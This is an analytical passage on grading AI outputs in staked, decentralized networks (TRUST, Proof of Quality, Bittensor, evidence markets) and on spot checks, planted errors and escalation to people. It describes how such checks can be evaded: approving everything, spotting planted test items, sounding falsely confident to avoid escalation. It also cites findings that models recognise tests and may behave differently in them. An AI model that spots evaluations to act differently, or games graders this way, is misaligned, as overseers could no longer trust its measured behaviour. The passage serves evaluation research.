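A network can detect some errors just by comparing graders' verdicts. If two graders give opposite verdicts on 30% of reviews, one of them must be wrong on at least 15%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to work out every combination of accuracies that is consistent with a set of verdicts. It doesn't assume that graders err independently, so the possibilities include graders with correlated errors. However, if graders always agree, the network can't tell from their verdicts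 alone whether they are all right or all wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues detect shared errors by asking each grader two opposite questions. For example, a network could ask separately whether a review covers every trial that could change its conclusion and whether it omits any such trial. Exactly one answer should be yes, so two graders who answer yes to both questions must share a mistake, even if nobody knows which answer is right. On three of the study's datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%.

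The check doesn't catch graders that are consistently wrong. If two graders wrongly mark "the review covers every important trial" as true and "the review leaves out an important trial" as false, their answers look the same as those of two correct graders. Training a grader to be consistent removes contradictions but not necessarily errors, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the graders are right.

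A detector was also trained in the study to pick out shared errors from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on data like its training data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It needed labelled examples and access to both models' internal activity, and operators who rent a closed model don't have that access. A classifier trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better with the same kind of access, scoring 0.90. The most effective way to find two weak graders' shared errors seems to be to use a stronger grader.

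### Comparing reasons when votes are split

If at least one grader has found the problem, the network doesn't need to count votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps to form a tree. Where the reasoning splits, another model compares the evidence on each branch and chooses which one to follow, without having to solve the whole problem again.

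In tests mainly on mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The largest gains came on problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The method answered 65% of these correctly on one mathematics test and 82% on another.

For the hospital, this would mean that six graders who call the review acceptable don't automatically outvote one who names a missing trial. The decision would depend on whether that trial exists and overturns the conclusion, much as in a dispute, but nobody would have to post a bond. However, a single model would again be making the decision, and it can share the majority's errors. Yang and colleagues found that such models tend to favour the branch with more supporters. They used problems with known answers to train theirs to resist this.

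## Staked networks built to grade AI outputs

TRUST also breaks reasoning into steps, but it has a panel of staked reporters judge each step. It is one of several networks that apply parts of the oracle design to AI outputs. Some have so far run only in simulation, while Bittensor already pays real money.

### TRUST's panels of programs, models and people

Huang and colleagues sort a model's reasoning into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations such as 45 − 35 = 10. Programs check the arithmetic, language models check ordinary steps, and people judge the hardest ones. The reporters seal their votes, and the reasoning as a whole passes if enough of its segments pass.

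A 2026 version of the design, also by Huang and colleagues, illustrates why the steps matter. Two models calculate a patient's stroke-risk score, and both get the correct answer of 2. But one confuses the patient's age with his weight and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, so it could easily be wrong about the next patient. This version requires approval from two thirds of a panel's stake. Huang and colleagues expect programs to handle 60% to 70% of segments for a cent or less each, and people to handle 5% to 10% for $1 to $10 each.

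For the hospital's literature review, a program could check that the cited studies exist, and a model could compare each sentence with its source. The missing trial is harder to catch because it isn't in any segment. TRUST shows reporters only their assigned segments and a little context, to protect developers' secrets. Nobody would look for omissions unless the network added that as a separate task.

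### What TRUST pays honest and lazy reporters

Human reporters who disagree with the consensus are not always slashed. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the probability is

0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − r)

where r is the reporter's reputation, from 0 to 1. A vote that matches the consensus earns 6 tokens, and a slashed vote loses 8. The example assumes that honest people are wrong 30% of the time. At the lowest reputation, an honest person earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 tokens per segment. A malicious person who always votes wrongly loses 0.5 × 8 = 4.0.

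This comparison leaves out lazy reporters, such as those who approve everything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are correct. The table applies the same payments to four reporters. It assumes that the consensus is always right, that 80% of segments are correct, and that each reputation has settled at the reporter's rate of agreement:

| Reporter | Matches the consensus | Average payment per segment |
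|---|---|---|
| Honest person, wrong 30% of the time | 70% | +3.5 |
| Approves everything | 80% | +4.4 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | +1.6 |
| Always votes wrongly | 0% | −4.0 |

Approving everything pays better than honest work. Even flipping a coin is profitable, because about two thirds of the coin-flipper's wrong votes go unpunished. Guessers lose money in Huang and colleagues' simulation, but these payments would not produce that result. Huang and colleagues recognise that some reporters will approve everything, and suggest catching them with planted errors.

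### What the proofs leave out

Huang and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest reporters almost certainly profit and malicious ones almost certainly lose. In their example, a person who judges one segment a minute for 24 hours has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of finishing without a profit. A probability that small depends on the errors being independent, but someone who misunderstands a topic will make the same mistake on many segments in a row.

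The proofs also treat the correct vote as known, whereas the network can only check whether votes match the consensus. The incentive analysis covers only people, leaving out programs and language models because they are "verifiable, hence always correct", even though the voting analysis gives language models an error rate of 5%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that stakes would make the operator of an AI grader more careful.

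The 2026 version has a section on correlated errors, but its main theorem still relies on independent votes. The paper also contains an arithmetic mistake. In its example, each of five panelists has a 10% chance of being malicious and, if honest, a 30% chance of being wrong, and at least four must vote correctly. Huang and colleagues put the chance of that at 84.7%, but it is only 39%, because each vote is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

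### How TRUST performed

In the main test, Huang and colleagues used 200 samples of reasoning whose steps already had correct labels. They then flipped a share of the votes to imitate corrupt reporters:

| Share of votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote of models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

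Huang and colleagues write that TRUST's advantage grows with corruption, but in their own figures its lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0. Flipping votes reasonably imitates a few bribed or faulty reporters, but it doesn't test what happens when most of the panel misses the same errors.

A second test examined whether models favour their own reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B each wrote out reasoning for 200 questions, and several auditors judged it. TRUST was right 34.1% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B alone was right 60.9%. Huang and colleagues prefer TRUST because GPT-OSS-20B's approval rate was 44 points higher for its own reasoning than for the other model's. But a 20-billion-parameter model probably reasons better than one with 1.5 billion, so some of that gap may reflect accuracy rather than favouritism. Qwen-7B, which wrote none of the reasoning, also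 beat TRUST, with 38.4%.

The low scores are themselves a problem. If the verdicts were pass or fail, coin flips would have been right half the time. Most of the single models scored well below that. A majority vote scored 26.8%, slightly less than the average model, which fits Condorcet's theorem.

The third test added fifteen computer science PhD students, who helped check reasoning about ten school mathematics problems. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, which combines the share of errors an auditor finds with the share of its alarms that are right. People working without TRUST scored 0.77, and single models scored 0.50 or less. When the researchers split the reasoning at random or into fixed lengths instead of by level, TRUST's score fell to 0.40. The way TRUST divides the work therefore seems to matter a great deal, though ten easy problems are weak evidence. None of the three tests compared reporters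 with and without money at stake.

### Proof of Quality

Proof of Quality is a scheme for networks that pay people to run language models for others. For each output, the network picks a few reporters, called evaluators, who score it from 0 to 10. Their combined score determines what the person running the model earns. Researchers at the company DGrid AI have developed the scheme in a series of papers. Their simulations include payments and trust weights but no deposits.

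To check whether the scores were any good, *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) compared them with token-level F1, and later papers kept this measure. It counts the words that an output shares with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The measure works well for short factual answers but could be badly misleading for a literature review. The measure ignores articles, so if the reference is "the trial found no benefit" and the output is "the trial found a benefit", precision is 1 and recall is 0.75. The output scores 0.86 despite reversing the finding.

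*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* tested ways of combining scores on 2,000 outputs from five small language models. Half were answers to questions about a passage and half were news summaries. The five evaluators were also small models, and they used an answer key, measuring how similar each output was to the reference answer.

Even with the key, one evaluator's scores on the questions had a correlation of −0.64 with F1, meaning it tended to score worse answers higher. Over all the outputs, the average of the five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.58 with F1, and the median had a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the best single evaluator. A median can therefore protect a network from one bad grader in five without anyone knowing which grader is bad.

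When four of the five evaluators in a simulated attack were malicious and lowered their scores, payments to the people running the models fell by 52% under simple averaging and 57% under the median, which follows whichever side has the majority. Trust weights made almost no difference, giving results within 0.1 percentage points of the simple average in every kind of attack with four malicious evaluators.

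The paper gives two reasons. First, the network measures trust by distance from the consensus, which the malicious evaluators help set. Second, ordinary disagreements are small, so many evaluators' weights can drift up to the maximum and no longer distinguish between them.

The payments also favoured speed over quality. TinyLlama, the fastest of the five language models, earned 0.63 per job with an average quality of 0.21, while Llama 3.2 3B earned 0.68 with an average quality of 0.54. Someone choosing a model to run would have little reason to pay for the better one.

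### Grading without the reference answer

*PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to score outputs without reference answers, because a live network has none. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini provided the training scores, so the small models may also have learned the larger models' mistakes.

On 300 new outputs, the best grader's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with F1. The correlation was 0.83 on questions but only 0.20 on summaries. Tian and colleagues mostly blame F1 for the low figure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference. That is plausible, but it also means the test can't show whether the grader judges summaries well. This matters for literature reviews, which are much more like summaries than short factual answers.

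The evaluators tended to agree more about worse outputs (the correlation between agreement and F1 was −0.21). Two of them were unreliable, and better evaluators might not show this pattern. Still, a network that treated agreement as a sign of quality would have tended to favor the worse outputs here.

Tian and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight of each part of the score during a simulation, in most versions by comparing a small sample of outputs with reference answers. None of the adjustments raised average rewards. They explain that weights that bring the score closer to true quality can move it away from the consensus, which determines the rewards.

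### Bittensor's scores and stakes

Bittensor is a blockchain network divided into subnets, each a market for one AI task, such as answering prompts or translating text. People called miners do the work, and validators score it. Other holders of Bittensor's token can add their stake to a validator's and share the earnings. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) puts the token's total value in 2025 at about $2.1 billion.

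Yuma consensus, the rule for combining scores, takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and pulls outlying scores towards it. Suppose a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0.2, and two others with 20% each give it 0.8. The weighted median is 0.2, so the rule lowers the two higher scores to 0.2, and the miner's pay reflects only the large validator's score. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the median, so the two dissenters also earn less over time.

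Lui and Sun, who work for another decentralized AI company, FLock.io, examined 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held enough stake to control the result. One person can own many wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

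Rewards followed stake more closely than performance:

| | Correlation of rewards with stake | Correlation of rewards with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

These figures measure performance by what validators think. A validator's performance is how closely its scores match the median, and a miner's is how much validators trust its outputs. The records contain no correct grades, so nobody can tell from them whether the best-paid miners produced the best work.

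Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for matching the consensus, partly to discourage them from copying each other's scores. This could easily encourage copying instead, because a validator that copies the majority will match the median almost perfectly. Their other main proposal is to cap the stake that counts at a level that affects only the largest 12% of holders. As with Allora's adjustment, a large holder might avoid the cap by splitting its stake between wallets.

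The data end the day before an upgrade changed how Bittensor divides new tokens between subnets. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect the concentration of stake, so current figures could be quite different.

### Betting on which model is better

*Evidence Markets* replaces the vote on an output with a market on a question such as which of several models is best at a task. Traders can bet on the answer, submit evidence, or both. In that example, each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer. An AI grader decides whether to accept each piece, and the market closes once the grader has accepted a fixed number.

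Traders earn more for test questions that separate the models. One measure of a question's value is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With five models, a question that only one can answer is worth 4, and one they all answer correctly is worth 0. This rewards people for finding something new, which ordinary voting doesn't. But if the submitted answer is wrong and only one model makes the same mistake, the question is also worth 4. The market relies on the AI grader to reject such questions, and the grader may make the same mistake.

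Anyone who thinks the AI grader has ruled wrongly can bid for the right to challenge the ruling. The highest bidder posts a stake and writes a counter-argument, and the same AI grader then decides again. It may misjudge the evidence a second time, and nobody can overrule it. Gensyn, whose researchers helped write the paper, has elsewhere proposed letting a supermajority of token holders overrule a model.

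The market doesn't automatically name the model with the most correct answers as the winner. It draws the winner at random, giving model i a probability proportional to

exp(θᵢ/τ)

where θᵢ is the share of accepted questions that the model answered correctly. The setting τ determines how random the draw is. Some randomness is necessary because traders could otherwise profit by withholding questions that hurt the model they had bet on. To limit the total change in probabilities that one trader can cause to ε, the market needs

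τ ≥ (trader's share of all the evidence)/ε

Suppose a trader holds 10 of the 100 test questions, and the designer wants to stop the trader from changing either of two models' chance of winning by more than five percentage points. That is a total change of 0.1, so τ must be at least 1. At τ = 1, if one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the other 60%, the better model wins only 55% of the time. According to the paper, whoever set up the market can ignore the draw and use the collected questions to compare the models directly. The draw then serves mainly to settle the bets.

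A similar market on whether the hospital's review is acceptable would pay someone to find the missing trial. But the draw depends on the share of evidence on each side, and every accepted item counts equally, so dozens of small studies could outweigh one decisive trial. The paper contains no experiment, so it's unknown how well the AI grader or the traders would do in practice.

### How the four systems compare

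| System | Who has money at risk | What counts as correct | Who decides last | Shared errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | Reporters, who can lose deposits | The panel's vote | Human experts, in a dispute | Not in the 2025 tests |
| Proof of Quality | Evaluators, who can lose pay and influence | The combined score of a few evaluators | The same evaluators | No, only how scores relate to each other and to F1 |
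| Bittensor | Validators and the token holders who back them | The stake-weighted median | Whoever holds most of the stake | Not in Lui and Sun's study |
| Evidence markets | Traders and challengers | Evidence that the AI grader accepts | The same AI grader | No experiment |

TRUST is the only one of the four that gives people a defined role in settling disputes and the only one that states an error rate for its models. That rate, 5%, is an assumption about standard reasoning tasks, and the models in TRUST's own tests were wrong much more often.

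### Proving that a computation ran

Some networks check only whether an operator ran the model it claims to have run, which is easier than judging the quality of the output. One method is a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced the output. Another uses a secure area of a processor that signs a record of what it ran. Huang and colleagues describe both methods and note that neither shows whether the output is good.

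*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain on which AI agents do business, also states this limit. It aims to prove "computational correctness, not semantic output quality", and leaves disputes about bad outputs to future work. Proof of Quality instead assesses the outputs themselves, because its developers think cryptographic proofs require too much computation for large-scale use. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) says the main difficulty is then designing a good measure of quality.

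The two kinds of evidence catch different failures in the hospital's network:

| What went wrong | Would a proof of computation catch it? |
|---|---|
| The operator never ran its grader | Yes |
| The operator substituted a cheaper model | Yes |
| The operator changed the grade afterwards | Yes, if the proof covers the submitted grade |
| The operator didn't give the grader the references | Only if the proof covers the grader's inputs |
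| The grader read everything and still missed the trial | No |

A proof of computation could nevertheless improve a grading network. Much of the case for penalising disagreement is that the network can't otherwise tell a careless operator from a careful one. If operators could prove they ran an approved grader on the review and all eighty references, the network could pay them for that work whether or not they matched the consensus. The operator whose grader found the missing trial would then lose nothing by reporting it. The network could also confirm which model each operator runs, which it would need to do to choose graders that make different mistakes.

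The time needed to produce the proofs may matter less for grading than for a chatbot, because the hospital can wait hours for a verdict. But even perfect proofs would establish only that seven approved graders had read the review and five had called it acceptable.

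## Trusted checks on a sample and escalation to people

Checking whether those five graders are right requires ground truth for some reviews, but not all. If specialists grade a random sample, and operators can't tell in advance which reviews will be in it, the network can pay operators for being right instead of for agreeing with each other.

### How many reviews to check

Suppose the network draws a share q of the reviews at random after operators have sealed their votes, and specialists grade those reviews. An operator gains R if its verdict matches the specialists' and loses P if it doesn't. On every other review it earns a flat fee. If careful work raises an operator's accuracy by Δ, it is worth (R + P)Δ on a checked review and q(R + P)Δ on an average one. Careful work therefore pays when

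q(R + P)Δ > c

where c is its extra cost. In the earlier example, the strong model costs 0.9 tokens more than the cheap one and is right 90% of the time instead of 85%. At the earlier reward of 6 and penalty of 8, the better accuracy wouldn't cover that cost even if specialists checked everything. With a reward of 60 and a penalty of 80, it is worth 7 tokens on a checked review. The network then needs to check 0.9/7, or about 13%, of the reviews.

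The other operators' verdicts don't affect these payments, so an operator whose grader finds the missing trial does best by reporting it, even if the operator expects the other six to report "acceptable".

Gao and colleagues derive the same rule for students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants supplying the trusted grades. They also compare two ways to pay for unchecked grades, a flat fee and peer prediction. The flat fee never needs more checks than the peer prediction rules they examine. Peer prediction can make it profitable for everyone to report a shared cue such as length, and the checks then have to outweigh that profit.

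Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute how general this result is. They cite simulations in which peer prediction motivated people who were already making a reasonable effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks. They also point out that harsh penalties can make a very small sample sufficient, but that most platforms can't take money from the people they pay. A staked network can, which is perhaps the best argument for using stakes in grading. The size of the stake still limits the penalty. If only 1% of reviews were checked, the reward and penalty in the example would have to total 1,800 tokens, and the hospital's operators have staked 100 each.

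Networks that audit computation use a similar rule. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, the audit rate times the slashed stake must be at least the cost that cheating saves. Those audits rerun the model and catch only cheats, but a wrong grade can be an honest mistake, so large penalties for wrong grades also make honest operators' incomes less predictable.

The rule has to compare careful work with the best lazy strategy. If nine out of ten reviews are acceptable, always reporting "acceptable" is again as accurate as using the strong model, so Δ is zero and no amount of checking makes the strong model worth buying. Gao and colleagues avoid this by subtracting matches between a reporter's grades and trusted grades on different items. Some peer prediction rules do the same with a peer's grades. Always reporting "acceptable" then earns nothing, while using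 the strong model earns 0.144 points per checked review.

Another option is to check some verdicts more often than others. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a system for peer grading, teaching assistants regrade a random sample by default, but an instructor can direct more checks at high grades. The assistants also mark the quality of each student's grading, which could give credit for careful work that led to a wrong grade. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) analyses rules that make the chance of a check depend on the reported grade. The hospital might check "acceptable" verdicts more often, since those could hide a missing trial.

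### How far a few trusted grades can stretch

Trusted grades are expensive, so a network might try to use a few of them to correct many AI grades. Suppose AI graders call 85% of a model's reviews acceptable, but on a sample that specialists also grade, the AI graders' approval rate is 20 percentage points higher than the specialists'. Subtracting that gap gives a corrected estimate of 65%.

This removes the graders' average bias, but the correction is only as precise as the sample allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied how many trusted grades such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between AI grades and trusted grades, even an unlimited supply of AI grades can't multiply the value of the trusted ones by more than

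1/(1 − ρ²)

They prove that ρ² is at most one half when the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, AI grades can at most halve the number of trusted grades needed, and the saving is often smaller. If 90% of a model's outputs are acceptable and a grader judges 85% of both good and bad outputs correctly, ρ² is about 0.26, and 100 trusted grades combined with AI grades give an estimate as precise as about 135 trusted grades alone.

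In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The proof covers any yes/no grade that stands in for a trusted check, including a panel's consensus. The limit doesn't hold where checking an output is much easier than producing it, such as when a grader only has to confirm that a cited study exists.

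Dorner and colleagues also show that a grader can agree with experts most of the time and still rank models wrongly. A grader with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it could put them in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. On yes/no questions, suppose several models correctly answer every question the grader does, plus some it gets wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best of these models receives the lowest score.

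*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model's outputs may not suit another's. A public leaderboard might therefore need trusted grades for every model it ranks. Even with a corrected average, the hospital wouldn't know whether its own review is acceptable.

### Planted errors

A network can get more checks from each specialist by planting errors. A specialist verifies one good review, and the network makes several bad versions of it, perhaps by removing a crucial trial or inventing a study. The correct grade for each version is known because the network created the fault.

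*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test AI graders on clinical notes. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes and planted a single error in one note of each pair. Convincing omissions were hard to make. A checking panel rejected 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

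The best of eight standard grader designs scored the flawed note below its clean version 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 63% when a fact was missing (ties count as half, so chance is 50%). Given one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. A network that planted only invented studies could therefore give top marks to graders that rarely detect a missing trial.

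Graders did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. The hospital's operators could likewise have their graders list the relevant trials before opening the review.

Graders also need access to whatever would reveal the error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the actions of AI agents that work with patient records. Graders needed to see what the record system had returned, because an agent's final answer could hide the fault.

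Planted errors stop working if operators can recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The transcripts were whole conversations, so a review with one trial removed may be harder to spot. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that test results may not carry over to real use if models recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In a grading network, operators would also have a financial reason to look for the tests.

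Suppose 13% of reviews are planted, and a cheap program flags 80% of those and 20% of the ordinary ones. An operator could run the strong model only on flagged reviews, which are 28% of the total, and keep 80% of the extra income from careful work for 28% of the extra cost. Only 3.6% of the unflagged reviews are planted, so careful work on them would be worthwhile only if the reward and penalty totaled about 500 tokens, instead of 140.

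A network can make planted reviews harder to spot by using the same models to write both planted and ordinary reviews. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested for this, whichever company made it, rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use. The network can avoid the risk of reporters spotting planted reviews by selecting real ones after the votes are in, but each of these needs a new trusted grade.

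A grader may do better on planted errors than on natural ones even if it doesn't recognise the test. The design that scored 94% on Fox and colleagues' added and altered text scored 83% on errors that physicians had labelled in other texts, though in the second task the grader had no source to check against. The cut-offs that Fox and colleagues set on planted errors also didn't carry over to notes from commercial products.

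The gap could be wider if specialists can grade only some kinds of work. Operators who know which kinds these are have no incentive to take care with the rest, and an honest grader's record on work that specialists can grade may be weak evidence of how well it grades other work.

### AI models on oracle questions

Tests on prediction-market questions show how much models' accuracy can vary by subject. Researchers can check the models' answers against the known outcomes.

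Chainlink tested a GPT-4o-based system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each from a market with more than $100,000 in trading. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) report that it was right 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% accuracy on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. A network that could check only sports questions would overestimate this system's accuracy on politics by about 15 percentage points. Vass and colleagues doubt that consensus alone can remove biases that models pick up from shared training data, even though Chainlink's business is combining reports from many sources.

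Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models do better than one. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, all using the same search results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.43% |
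| Vote after a round of debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote's lead over the best model is 12 questions, and Kota reports no significance test. A majority of three such models would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. But their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. Sharing the search results probably raised the correlations. For example, all three models wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten sources mentioned him. Seven graders could likewise all miss a trial if they used the same search engine.

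Kota attributes the poor result after debate to confident models talking others out of right answers. That can explain only a small part of it, because the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong during the debate and 43 from wrong to right. Their answers in that run were already worse before the debate began, which Kota doesn't explain.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on harder questions, asking them to reproduce the final results of 259 disputed Polymarket markets. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result 89.58% of the time, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, 71.43%. The paper treats UMA's votes as the ground truth, but many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket, so a model that agrees with them may still be wrong. For example, a model that concluded Zelensky had worn a suit would be marked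 wrong because UMA voted the other way. The researchers told the models in the prompt to use only information from before each vote, but that may not have kept later reports out.

### Which questions to send to people

A network could let AI graders settle the easy cases and send the hard ones to people, but it would need a way to tell them apart. The wording of a question seems to help little. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

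Disagreement between models is a better signal. In Kota's test, unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and split ones 57.8%. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.87% of the time, and they covered 47% of the questions. The next table uses Kota's figures to estimate how many of the 1,189 final answers would be wrong under three rules, depending on how often the people who receive the hard cases are right:

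| Sent to people | Number sent | Wrong if people are always right | Wrong if people are right 90% of the time | Wrong if people are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 203 | 203 | 203 |
| Split votes | 211 | 114 | 135 | 198 |
| Split votes and low-confidence unanimous ones | 626 | 12 | 75 | 262 |

Sending people only the split votes misses more than half of the errors, because the models made those errors unanimously. Adding the low-confidence answers removes most of the remaining errors, but people then have to decide more than half of the questions. Kota chose the confidence cut-off on the same questions used to test it, so results might be somewhat worse on new questions.

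If a specialist's verdict on a literature review cost 500 tokens, sending 53% of reviews to specialists would add an average of 263 tokens per review to the hospital's 70-token fee. Sending only the reviews with split votes would add about 89. Escalation would also add delay, since Kota puts a UMA vote at 48 to 96 hours and the hospital's specialist would need a week.

Escalating only split votes lets operators avoid checks by all reporting "acceptable" without reading anything. The network therefore has to check a random share of unanimous verdicts as well. If escalation depends on stated confidence, operators can also avoid specialists by setting their graders to sound certain. The models in Kota's test had no incentive to do this.

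### When people can't judge the answer either

The last column of the table shows what happens if people aren't good at the hard cases. The models' majority was already right on 69% of the 626 questions that the strictest rule sends to people, so anyone less accurate than that on those questions would make the results worse.

For some kinds of error, experts may well be less accurate. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Written answer keys can be unreliable too. When they compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the consultation transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the datasets averaged about 7 and 11 per note.

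Spot checks by people who miss the same things as the reporters would recreate the problem they were meant to solve. Suppose specialists with only an hour per review notice an omitted trial 30% of the time. With a reward of 60 tokens and a penalty of 80, an operator who knows about the trial expects to lose 38 tokens on a checked review by reporting "not acceptable" and to gain 18 by reporting "acceptable". Gao and colleagues' result allows trusted grades to be noisy but assumes they are unbiased, and specialists who tend to overlook omissions are biased.

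As in a dispute, specialists are more likely to recognise a missing trial if someone points it out, so the network can show them what the graders found. There is a little evidence that this works. On ten clinical notes, Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact method and their best ordinary grader gave opposite results. A physician on the research team, judging the notes without knowing which method gave which result, agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time. But if no grader mentions the trial, the specialist has to find it without help.

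More expertise doesn't help when informed people disagree about what the question means. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an article from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and the contract didn't make clear whether to go by official results or credible reporting. Like Gensyn, the article proposes committing to a specific AI model in advance. It argues that the model needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can price in its known tendencies. That may be good enough for a bet, but a hospital that relies on a literature review to treat patients needs the grade to be right. Predictable errors would also make it easier for a developer to get a bad review approved.
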